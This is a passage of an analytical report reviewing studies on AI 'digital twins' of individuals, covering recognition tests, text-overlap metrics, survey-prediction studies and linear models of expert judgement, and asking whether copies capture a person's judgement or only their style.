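Ranking single replies does not capture how people respond to each other in a conversation. Shi and colleagues had 114 participants chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or an AI copy of that person. The copies were based on twelve people. After each chat, the participant said whether the partner had been human or an AI.

| Partner | Chats in which participants said "human" |
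|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Small model fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Small model fine-tuned on all available messages | 42% |
| The same model with memory | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The prompted models also had a memory system and a sample of the person's messages. Participants could tell they were AI because the replies were too polished and enthusiastic. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well imitate better from a prompt alone. Participants also took their real friend for an AI in 29% of chats (last row), so a perfect copy would score about 71%.

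Adding memory made no clear difference to the pass rate. It may have helped in conversations about personal experience, where the average humanness rating rose from 3.50 to 4.17 out of 7, but with about a hundred chats per version, that difference could be chance. The copies with memory also often inserted remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong.

Many participants identified the copies by asking about the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where their partner was at that moment, without noticing anything wrong with the imitation. A copy of the adviser would fail the same questions even if its advice were perfect.

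Shi and his co-authors also found that participants did better if they often texted with the source or had experience of AI. Even friends and siblings struggled if they seldom exchanged messages with the source. This suggests that participants relied heavily on knowing how the source types. A business partner who could predict the adviser's decisions but always talked to her face to face might therefore do badly.

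The fine-tuned copies had their own flaw, sometimes changing the subject or their opinion mid-chat. Shi and colleagues suspect this comes from real messages, which often respond to events outside the conversation. If a friend changes her mind because of a phone call, the archive contains the change but not the call. The adviser's unrecorded accounts cause the same problem for a copy of her.

### A copy against the person's friends

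Wellyanto and colleagues also tested their retrieval-based copy of the lead author in the guessing game their students had played. The interrogators had to pick the real person out of two chat partners. All of them were friends or colleagues of the lead author and had known him for two to thirteen years.

In ten rounds the copy played against a friend who was imitating the author, and the interrogator chose the copy seven times. In twenty further rounds it played against the author himself, and the interrogator chose the author 13 times. If the interrogator had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time in the first set and about a quarter of the time in the second. The results therefore don't establish that the copy is more convincing than the author's friends or less convincing than the author. They also don't establish that it is as convincing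 as he is, because a real difference could easily go undetected in twenty rounds.

The design raises further doubts. The rounds always came in the same order, so participants had read the copy's messages before they compared it with the author. The author also had to keep up two chats at once, while the copy used a separate instance for each of its chats.

In interviews afterwards, several participants said the copy overdid the author's style. It used too many emojis, repeated the same greeting three times, and said "let's gooooo" early, although the author tends to save it for the end of a conversation. Some also noticed differences in behaviour. One said the author would have been more proactive. Another had called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, and said the author "would've pushed back".

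Of the evidence from the recognition experiments, these last remarks come closest to addressing judgement, because they concern what the author would do and not how he would word it. But they are only remarks by individual participants, and the prompt could have caused the behaviour, since it told the model to stay on topic.

In the rounds with only human players, Wellyanto and his co-authors sorted the clues that players mentioned into twelve kinds. Most groups relied on four of them: word choice, typing habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of how diligent or outgoing the person was. Players rarely mentioned values or preferences, even though they had many decisions to observe. They spent each round planning how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or deal with a bomb in a museum.

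Wellyanto and colleagues also found that the copy's character depended on the archive it drew on. An early version that used only family messages was polite and reserved, and one that used only Tinder messages was aggressively flirtatious. A copy built from the adviser's sessions would presumably talk as she talks to clients. Her sister might not recognise it, but that would not be evidence against it as an adviser.

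### Measuring phrasing by computer

Human judges are slow and few, so researchers often let software compare a copy's reply with the real one. The simplest measures count shared words. If the two replies have $m$ words in common, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{\text{words in the copy's reply}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{\text{words in the real reply}}$$

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is based on precision, and the ROUGE measures, from summarisation, are based on recall. Both have versions in which matching word order also raises the score.

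A count of matching words doesn't measure whether the advice is right. The adviser told the client with healthy margins and little cash, "Look, wait. It's not your prices that worry me, it's your bank balance." The copy that gave the wrong advice said, "Look, raise them. It's not your customers who are nervous, it's you." Five of its twelve words match hers, for a precision of 0.42. The stiff reply that correctly advised postponing the increase shares none of its thirteen words with hers and scores zero. A copy that repeated her reply but replaced "wait" with "raise" would score 0.92.

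BERTScore, a newer measure, compares words by meaning, using lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word in the context of its sentence. It would give the stiff reply some credit, because "postpone" is close in meaning to "wait". But it can also rate opposites such as "raise" and "lower" as similar, because they appear in similar sentences.

Length also distorts the counts, because a longer reply has more chances to include any given word. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the memory copy without fine-tuning had the highest recall, 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the fine-tuned copy. They read this as a sign that memory ties a reply to the volunteer's past, but length may explain the difference, since the copies without fine-tuning tended to write longer replies. Their precision was also lower, as one would expect if length was the reason. The same caution applies to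 the finding that the best copy's scores improved as the researchers added older messages, up to about eight years' worth, and then levelled off.

In **authorship attribution**, researchers train a program to tell several people's writing apart by countable features, then check whether it assigns a copy's text to the right person. This doesn't need a matching reply. Wellyanto and colleagues list typical features: word frequencies, sentence length, sentence structure, and character-level habits such as unusual spellings. Hosseini and his co-authors trained a classifier of this type on their five elderly participants.

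Attribution doesn't measure what the text recommends, and it can score an exaggerated copy higher than an accurate one. If the adviser opens one reply in three with "Look", a copy that opens every reply that way gives the program more evidence that she is the author, but her friends would soon find it odd.

### Manner without content

*REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning improves both manner and content. Ten people each chatted with two partners for about three weeks. For each person, the researchers fine-tuned a model on one of the two conversations and had it predict that person's messages in the other.

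Fine-tuning improved most measures of manner. The model matched whether a message was reflective (described the speaker's own thoughts or feelings) 77% of the time, up from 62%. It also came closer to the person's level of empathy. Similarity of content hardly changed. Word overlap stayed at 0.14, and similarity of meaning rose from 0.76 to 0.78, which was not a significant change.

This fits the prediction that style comes first, but it is a weak test of judgement. The next message in a friendly chat may be about what somebody had for lunch, which no model could predict, and the participants were allowed to make things up. So content similarity might not have risen however well the model had learned how the person thinks. Lee and colleagues warn that casual chat is a poor guide to goal-directed conversations such as counselling.

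One of their measures bears on caution. They recorded whether each message contained a "grounding act", such as a clarifying question or a check that the speaker had understood. An adviser's request for missing facts would count. The model's agreement with the real person on this measure rose from 40% to 62%. But participants performed grounding acts in anywhere from about 4% to about half of their messages, so a model can improve its score by learning how often a person asks, without learning when a question is needed. The adviser never asked for accounts in her recordings, so a copy that learned her rate perfectly would never ask for them either.

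### Training on an author's views

If a model learns mostly phrasing from ordinary fine-tuning, a builder could add tasks that depend more on what the source thinks. In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with 638 essays by the Chinese writer Lu Xun. They first trained a model with 7 billion weights on the essays and on versions rewritten in the third person ("Lu Xun discusses..."), so that it would connect each view with the person who held it. They then trained it to pick his view from four options, to answer questions as he would, and to rewrite plain sentences in his style. They used a variant of LoRA in which all three tasks shared the table $A$ and each task had its own table $B$.

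The copy chose the right option 88% of the time, compared with 79% for the model it started from and 73% for GPT-4o. An AI judge, which is a language model used to score another model's answers, also rated its free answers from 1 to 5:

| Model | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.83 | 2.82 |
| GPT-4o | 3.21 | 2.54 |
| Lu Xun copy | 3.21 | 2.89 |

The copy improved on the starting model more in content than in style, the reverse of the usual pattern. It only equalled GPT-4o on content, although two human raters with literary training scored it higher, at 3.76 against 3.49. On the rewriting task, however, the copy's score for matching his style roughly doubled. Training can evidently teach a model more than phrasing if the tasks require more than phrasing.

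However, the model learned a set of published opinions. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the essays, and Wang and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the questions for testing. The model had also trained on the essays, so its training data probably included the passage that contained each answer. For example, the correct answer to a question about why Chinese literature had not progressed was that there had been no real revolution, which comes straight from the essay. The test had no questions about what Lu Xun would have thought of something he never wrote about. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the question-answering tasks, which were aimed at his thinking. Wang and colleagues tested versions without the third-person essays and without the special form of LoRA, but they didn't report one without those tasks.

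An essayist also has the advantage of writing down his reasons. Someone could turn the adviser's hundred sessions into a hundred questions with two options, "raise" or "wait", and nearly all of the training loss would then depend on her decision. But if the clients' descriptions still give no clue to their accounts, a model trained on those questions can do no better than answer "raise" every time.

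### What recognition can show about judgement

Suppose this copy also reproduces the adviser's phrasing. For each of the hundred clients, a colleague reads her reply and the copy's reply and has to pick hers. The colleague has not seen the accounts but knows that she says "raise" to about 70% of clients. For 70 clients both replies say "raise", so the colleague guesses and is right about 35 times. For the other 30, the adviser's reply says "wait" and the copy's says "raise". The colleague sensibly picks "raise", because it is her usual advice, and is wrong all 30 times. In total, the colleague picks the copy's reply in about 65 of the 100 comparisons, although the copy gives 30 clients advice that the adviser would not have given.

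If the colleague also sees the accounts and knows how she reads them, the result reverses, and the colleague recognises all 30 of her "wait" replies and picks the adviser in 65 of 100 comparisons. So recognition can detect a failure of judgement, provided the question calls for a decision and the judge knows the facts of the case and how the source would weigh them. The friends in these experiments mostly knew how the source wrote, and the prompts seldom called for a decision they could have predicted.

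Even a well-informed colleague would need many rounds. A rate of 65% means 13 correct choices out of twenty, and with that score Wellyanto and colleagues could not tell their copy from the author. It would take about 90 rounds to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 65% rate from guessing. AI judges that try to recognise whose persona file was used for an answer can run many more rounds, but they too need information about what the person would have decided.

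When people reject a copy, why they reject it matters more than how often. The adviser's colleagues might complain that it says "Look" too often, which is a problem of phrasing. But if they say that she would never have advised a price rise without checking the bank balance, the copy has a problem of judgement, which would remain even if every client mistook the copy for her. A more direct method is to ask the source the same question and compare the answers. Researchers have done this mainly with copies built from surveys.

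## Studies that compare a model's answers with the person's own

Comparing answers directly avoids the main weakness of recognition tests, because nobody has to guess what the person would have said. Surveys suit the method, since software can compare thousands of numerical and multiple-choice answers. None of the studies used recorded advice. The participants were mostly members of the public who answered questions about themselves, their opinions and small hypothetical choices.

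### Two-hour interviews and the 85% figure

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, the personality test and the games. The researchers built a copy of each participant by putting the interview transcript into a model's prompt and telling the model to answer as that person.

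The 2024 version of the study became known for one number, which was that the copies reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses, this does not mean that the copies got 85% of the answers right. The figure is a ratio:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the copy matches}}{\text{share that the person matches two weeks later}}$$

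If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers and the copy matches 68 of the original 100, the copy scores 68/80, or 85%. The division makes sense because a copy shouldn't lose points for missing an answer that the person would have changed. But it raises every score, including those of methods that use no information about the person. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The middle column shows their new results, and the last column divides each by 79.5%, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers.

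| Method | Answers matched | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Copy given only demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Copy given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Copy given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores a normalised 75%, so the interview's 87% is a smaller gain than it first appears. It closes about half the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency.

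Normalised accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose the adviser met the same client many times, with no memory of the earlier meetings, and said "raise" 80% of the time. Two of her answers would agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. A copy that always said "raise" would agree with her 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 80 / 68 = 118%.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the copies needed the participants' phrasing, by having a model turn each transcript into bullet points that kept only the facts. Copies given the bullet points matched 68.7% of answers, compared with 69.4% for copies given the full transcript. So a copy can reproduce most of the opinions it would get from an interview without seeing any of the person's phrasing. It helps that the interviews and the survey covered similar topics. Participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during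 the interview, and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. For example, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work.

The money games come closer to decisions, but the interviews did not improve predictions there. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies with the interview and the survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Copies given only demographics missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When the participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is involved. If so, a copy might be unable to predict what the adviser would tell a particular client, even if she had described her principles at length.

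### Five hundred questions, then nineteen new studies

The interview transcripts remain private, so outsiders cannot fully check that part of the work. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset that anyone can use. In it, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and shopping choices, then answered 88 of them again in a final round. Each copy received one participant's answers to the other questions and predicted the answers to these 88.

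Many of the answers were numbers, so the researchers measured how close the copy came:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{copy's answer} - \text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

A copy that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The copies averaged 71.7% and the participants' own repeated answers averaged 81.7%, a ratio of about 88%. Random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% of the participants' own score. The researchers tried more than ten variations, including other models, summaries instead of full answers, and fine-tuning, and all scored between 68% and 72%.

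The averages hide large differences on some decisions. One question described a flu with a 10% chance of killing those who caught it, and a vaccine that prevented it but carried a 5% chance of death. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their copies. Participants also judged a doctor's decision to operate more kindly when the operation had succeeded, while the copies approved of it either way. The copies' answers are arguably better, but correcting the participants' mistakes makes the copies less faithful to their judgement.

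Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. They compared copies that had received different amounts of information:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
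| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using hundreds of answers about a person instead of fourteen demographic facts improved accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The correlation column shows whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had copies that gave higher answers. The correlation rose with more information, but a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people.

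Peng and colleagues use an example to show how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Copies given only demographics answer 3 for both. Copies given everything answer 3 and 5. Each copy is still one point off, but the second pair ranks the two people in the right order.

The copies also showed five distortions. The first was insufficient individuation, in which the copies varied less than the people did and gave answers closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of their own sources. The second was stereotyping, since they resembled copies built only from demographics more than they resembled the people. Representation bias made them more accurate for participants who were better educated, richer or politically moderate. Their ideological biases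 included more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. The last was hyper-rationality, in which the copies' answers reflected knowledge their sources lacked and more careful reasoning.

In the adviser's case, the first two would make the copy sound like the model's generic version of a business adviser. The last would make it read a balance sheet in the standard way even where she reads it differently.

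Park and colleagues' rerun found stronger individuation. Copies given interviews and survey answers agreed with their own source on 73% of questions, and with a model that knew nothing about the person on 64%. A newer model may explain part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' result. Another likely reason is that many of the copies' inputs were answers to other questions from the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about topics far from anything in the participants' records. The copies were no less hyper-rational in the games, even with the newer model and the interviews.

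### How a copy can score 90 without knowing anyone

Suppose a survey asks people how far they trust nurses and politicians, from 0 to 100. The average human answer to a question, called the **item mean**, is 80 for nurses and 20 for politicians, and every answer is 10 points above or below its item mean. The table shows two respondents, Ruth and Omar, and two copying methods. Method A predicts the item mean for everybody. Method B correctly predicts whether each person is above or below the item mean but exaggerates the difference.

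| Person and question | Real answer | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, nurses | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| Ruth, politicians | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Omar, nurses | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Omar, politicians | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| **Average score out of 100** | | **90** | **90** |

Every prediction is 10 points off, so both methods score 90. But method A has no information about Ruth or Omar and would score 90 for every other respondent too.

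Computing a correlation across questions does not solve the problem. Over the four answers in the table, method A's predictions correlate with the real ones at 0.95 because everybody trusts nurses more than politicians. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 version of the interview study computed its correlations across questions, which is one reason they were so much higher than 0.197. To find out whether copies reflect differences between people, one has to compare across people on one question at a time. Method A then shows no correlation, since it gives Ruth and Omar the same answer, while method B's correlation is perfect.

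Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, checked how often researchers make this comparison. Of 52 empirical papers that used models in place of people, only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers over several questions, and none of the six reported how well the item mean would have done. Ahn and colleagues then ran the comparison themselves on four public datasets:

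| Dataset | Model | Item mean |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| A survey on the 2016 American election | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The item mean beat the models every time, though it had the advantage of being calculated from other participants' answers to the same question, which the models never saw. The result shows that a study can report accuracy in the seventies without any information about individuals, but it doesn't show that the models are useless. Some of the models are also old (the election survey used GPT-3). In Park and colleagues' rerun, copies with interviews and survey answers beat the most common answer by more than 13 points, so a strong model with rich records can sometimes outdo the average.

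For advice, each client corresponds to a question, and what advisers in general would tell that client corresponds to the item mean. If nine advisers in ten would tell a bakery to raise its prices, a copy that gives standard advice will probably agree with our adviser, even if the builder trained it on somebody else's sessions.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

Ahn and colleagues went on to measure how much there is to know about a person beyond the item mean, and how much of it the models captured. They split each answer into parts:

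$$z_{pi} = m_i + a_p + b_{pi} + e_{pi}$$

Here $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to question $i$, and $m_i$ is the item mean. The terms after $m_i$ make up the person's **deviation**. For Ruth's answer about nurses, the deviation is 90 − 80 = 10.

Part of a deviation is noise ($e_{pi}$). If Ruth happened to visit a kind nurse that morning, she might answer 90 today and 84 next month. Separating noise from stable differences requires asking the same people the same questions twice, as Toubia and colleagues did. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of deviations equals the stable share of their variance:

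$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{stable part})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{stable part}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})} = 0.612$$

61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable and 38.8% is noise. No copy can predict the noise, so 61.2% is the **test-retest ceiling**, the largest share of the variance any copy could predict given how consistently people repeat their own answers. This ceiling avoids the problem with normalised accuracy, which could exceed 100%. The model in this dataset predicted 5.3% of the variance, about 9% of the ceiling.

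The stable part has two components. The **person signal** ($a_p$) is a person's average deviation over all questions, and it would be large for someone who gives high answers to everything. The **person-by-item signal** ($b_{pi}$) is whatever stable deviation remains on a particular question. Ruth is 10 above the average on nurses and 10 below it on politicians, so her average deviation is zero and everything distinctive about her is person-by-item signal. The real data look much the same:

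| Part of the variance in deviations | Share |
|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. They fell short of 100% because they contain noise too.

The little that the models recovered was specific to the individuals. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant in Peng and colleagues' studies with predictions made for someone else, the share of variance predicted fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. Recovery depended heavily on the topic. On ten questions about government policies, the model recovered 13.4 points of person-by-item signal, compared with 0.4 points on 29 other questions that had nearly as much signal to recover. The participants'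 records included their party and political ideology, which presumably helped the model predict their answers to the policy questions.

Missing information explains only part of the failure. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the same records, using other participants' data to learn how the records related to each answer. It predicted 15.4% of the variance in *Twin-2K-500*, nearly three times as much as the language model. The records therefore contained useful information that the language model either did not use or could not interpret without other people's answers.

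With advisers in place of people and clients in place of questions, the person signal is an adviser's general boldness, so she may say "raise" more often than her colleagues do. The person-by-item signal is which clients she treats differently than her colleagues would, which is close to what this report calls judgement. A copy that had learned only her boldness would recommend price rises slightly more often than an average adviser would, and to the wrong clients. Nobody has measured whether the two signals have similar sizes among advisers.

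### Fine-tuning on many people's answers

One might expect fine-tuning to help, since it trains a model directly on human answers. In both cases where Ahn and colleagues could compare a fine-tuned model with its untuned version, it recovered less person-by-item signal:

| Test | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 4.31 points | 1.71 points |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 5.67 points | 0.52 points |

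In the new studies, fine-tuning raised the spread of the predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, which made the answers look more human in that respect. But the copies became worse at predicting who would give which answer, so a builder who checked only the spread would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

Park and colleagues found the opposite when they used LoRA to tune an open model on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. The same tuning with demographics in place of the interviews and survey answers reached only 62.2%. An important difference from the first test in the table is that their model was tuned on the same questions it was later tested on. The social science experiments also suggest that this matters. A model tuned on 170 of them predicted 7.6% of the variance in deviations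 in those experiments, but only 0.7% in the 40 left out of its tuning, where an untuned model predicted 1.8%. This does not obviously explain the drop in *Twin-2K-500*, for which Toubia and colleagues tuned a small model lightly on 500 participants.

All these models learned from many people's survey answers. A copy of the adviser would learn from one person's sessions, so the results don't transfer directly. Tuning on many people's answers can teach a model how people in general answer, but a model tuned only on her sessions would have no other advisers to average over. Survey answers also contain almost no phrasing, so phrasing could not have dominated the training as it would with her transcripts. The two failures in the table must therefore have some other cause, which might also affect a copy of her.

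### Opinion, memory and style scored separately

Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TwinVoice*, tried to separate the abilities that a copy needs. They collected replies from Chinese microblogs, Telegram chats and characters in novels. A model read a person's earlier messages and then either picked that person's real reply from four options or wrote a reply of its own, which an AI judge assessed. GPT-5 labelled each item according to six abilities:

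| Ability | What the copy has to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Opinion consistency | The person's stance |
| Memory recall | Details from the person's past |
| Logical reasoning | The way the person argues |
| Lexical fidelity | Word choice |
| Persona tone | Tone, such as sarcasm or warmth |
| Syntactic style | Sentence structure |

Averaged over the models and tasks, scores were highest for word choice and opinion, and lowest for tone and memory. Each pair contains one ability related to style and one related to content, so the scores don't fit a rule that models copy style well and content badly. Memory is the only weak point that appears in the scores, the paper's abstract and its conclusion. The abstract also lists syntax, and the conclusion also lists the stability of opinions.

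The scores don't fully separate the labelled abilities. In an item labelled "opinion", the person's stance was an important clue, but a model could still have picked the right reply by its vocabulary. Wrong options written by a language model may also be easier to rule out than real replies by other users. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 90% of the time for the novels, which used machine-written wrong options, and 54% of the time for the microblogs, which used real replies.

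Writing a reply was harder than choosing one. GPT-5 picked the right option 71% of the time, but when it wrote its own replies, the judge matched them to the real one only 48.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Du and colleagues report that models remain below the human baseline, but that baseline comes from 50 microblog items. GPT-5 got 30 right and the majority vote of three human experts got 33, which is too small a difference to show that the experts were better.

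None of the six abilities covers asking for missing facts or refusing to answer. A reply from the adviser such as "send me your accounts first" would count as tone, opinion or reasoning, and a builder could not tell from a high score on any of these whether the copy would say it at the right time.

### Personality tests and people far from the average

Two recent studies test copies with psychologists' long-established methods for checking whether a questionnaire measures what it should. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the *Twin-2K-500* test with six other models. Overall accuracy was again around 70%. The correlations between the copies' answers and the people's own were medium to large across questions within one person, but mostly below 0.30 across people on one question, where they were no better than chance for about half of the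 tasks. Predicting the average answer to each question for everyone would produce the same pattern.

The copies were again too rational. In the five models for which Zhang and Ma give a rate, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the copies refused the risky vaccine. The copies' predictions also tended to be too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones.

Zhang and Ma found that the relevance of the information mattered more than its quantity. For predicting personality, a small set of answers closely related to the traits worked nearly as well as the full record. A builder might conclude that ten sessions about prices are more useful for predicting a person's answers about prices than a hundred sessions about other things. In a second dataset, collected during the COVID-19 pandemic, they told the models the date and described current events. This hardly changed the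 accuracy of the predictions, even though the models usually recognised the dates and events.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used people's own words, which are closer to an adviser's recordings. They gave four models, GPT-4 and three small open ones, the Facebook posts of 125 users and had each model take a 60-question personality test as each user. The models are old by now, but the study's method of analysing errors is still useful.

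On openness to experience, measured from 1 to 5, GPT-4 with the posts was off by 0.50 on average. That was better than random draws from the general population, which were off by 0.68, but slightly worse than two of the small models without any posts, which were off by 0.47. When Di Cursi and colleagues grouped the users by openness, GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. It had done well on average by describing nearly everyone as fairly open, which most of these users were.

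Giving the models more of a user's posts did not reliably reduce the error. More recordings may therefore not make a copy more accurate, although newer models may use long records better. The models also did poorly on people far from the average. This matters for copies of advisers, because people are more likely to want a copy of someone whose advice is unusual.

### What survey answers can and cannot reveal about advice

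A survey could show whether a copy shares the adviser's opinions. A builder could ask the copy, the adviser and a group of other advisers the same fifty questions about pricing, then check whether the copy's answers are closer to hers than to the group's. This would not test whether the copy makes the same decisions as she does about particular clients.

Survey questions also contain all the facts a respondent is supposed to use. The person and the copy read the same sentence about the flu and the vaccine, so a copy's errors on surveys can't come from missing facts about the case. Theory suggests that missing facts are the main problem with advisory recordings. Even without that problem, the model in *Twin-2K-500* recovered only a tenth of the person-by-item signal.

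The survey format hides caution almost completely. Someone who has to choose a number from 1 to 7 cannot ask what other illnesses the patient has or say that the answer depends on them. If the adviser had to choose between "raise" and "wait" for a client whose accounts she had not seen, she would be making a decision she would never make in a session, and a copy that chose the same answer would get full marks.

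Finally, the test-retest ceiling for members of the public may not apply to an expert. Training and experience might make the adviser more consistent than someone answering a question about nurses for the first time, but she might also give the same client different advice on different days. We can't tell from her recordings, because each client appears in them only once.

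## Experiments on whether an expert's decisions carry over

Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, but an adviser's job is to judge clients' cases. Psychologists were modelling how individual experts judge cases long before language models existed. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, suggested using simple equations to find out how corn judges made their decisions. This older research offers the best evidence that a model can capture an expert's judgement, and its models produce only a number, with no phrasing.

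### Twenty-nine clinicians and their equations

The best-known experiment is in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), where the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reanalysed 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The clinicians saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

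For each clinician he then fitted an equation

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{11}x_{11}$$

where the $x$'s are a patient's 11 scores and the $w$'s are weights. He chose the weights so that $\hat{y}$ came as close as possible to that clinician's own ratings, and he did not use the diagnoses at all. Researchers call it bootstrapping when such an equation replaces the judge. The table shows how strongly the ratings and the equations' outputs correlated with the diagnoses:

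| | Clinicians | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate of the 29 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate of the 29 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All 29 clinicians' ratings averaged | 0.35 | 0.33 |

86% of the equations were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, though the gains were small. When Goldberg fitted the equations to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of comparisons. This was surprising because clinicians believed that the meaning of one score depended on the others, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

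These figures measure accuracy, not a copy's fidelity, which depends on how closely the equation agrees with the clinician. Goldberg's results imply an average correlation of 0.77 between the clinicians' ratings and their equations' outputs. If everyone above the average rating counts as psychotic, and ratings and outputs follow a bell curve, clinician and equation disagree on 22% of patients.

Part of that disagreement must come from the clinicians' own inconsistency. Goldberg cites earlier studies in which such equations predicted judges about as well as the judges' reliability allowed. He doesn't report how closely these 29 clinicians would have repeated their ratings, so it is unclear how close 0.77 is to the limit set by their consistency.

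### Why an equation can beat the person it imitates

Goldberg's explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. Boredom, tiredness and distractions affect a clinician's ratings, so the same profile may get a different rating on another day. On a Friday afternoon, our adviser might tell a bakery to raise its prices, when on Monday morning she would have told it to wait. If these lapses shift her decisions in both directions, an equation fitted to many of them largely averages out the lapses and keeps the rule.

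The equation that Goldberg uses to analyse the effect splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

$R_e$ is the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the recorded facts. $G$ is the correlation between that best sum and the judge's own weighted sum. $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's sum and the ratings the judge gave. $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, and it is positive when the judge knows something true that the sums miss.

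For the average clinician, $G$ was 0.68 and $R_e$ was 0.46, and their product is the equation's accuracy, 0.31. Multiplying by $R_s$, which was 0.77, reduces this to 0.24. The clinicians' additional knowledge ($C$ = 0.08) adds between 0.04 and 0.05, for a total close to their actual accuracy of 0.28. So they knew something that their equations missed, but this knowledge raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it.

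Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians also removes most of the inconsistency, which is why an equation could not improve on the average. The average was more accurate than the typical clinician's equation. A client who wants good advice and doesn't mind whose it is might therefore do better with the average view of several advisers than with a copy of one.

Later reviews found a similar advantage for equations, though perhaps a smaller one over experts. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 experimental settings, in which participants' judgements correlated with the truth at 0.55 on average and the equations that imitated them at 0.64. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered 52 tasks that resembled real decisions and that gave the judges no feedback. The equations did better than the judges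 in 42 of them. Their correlation with the truth was 0.12 higher than that of novices but only 0.03 higher than that of experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. Correcting for measurement error in a subset of the studies raised the estimated overall advantage from 0.07 to 0.23. It seems safe to expect an expert's equation to be about as accurate as the expert, and possibly more so.

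### Whose judgement did the equations capture?

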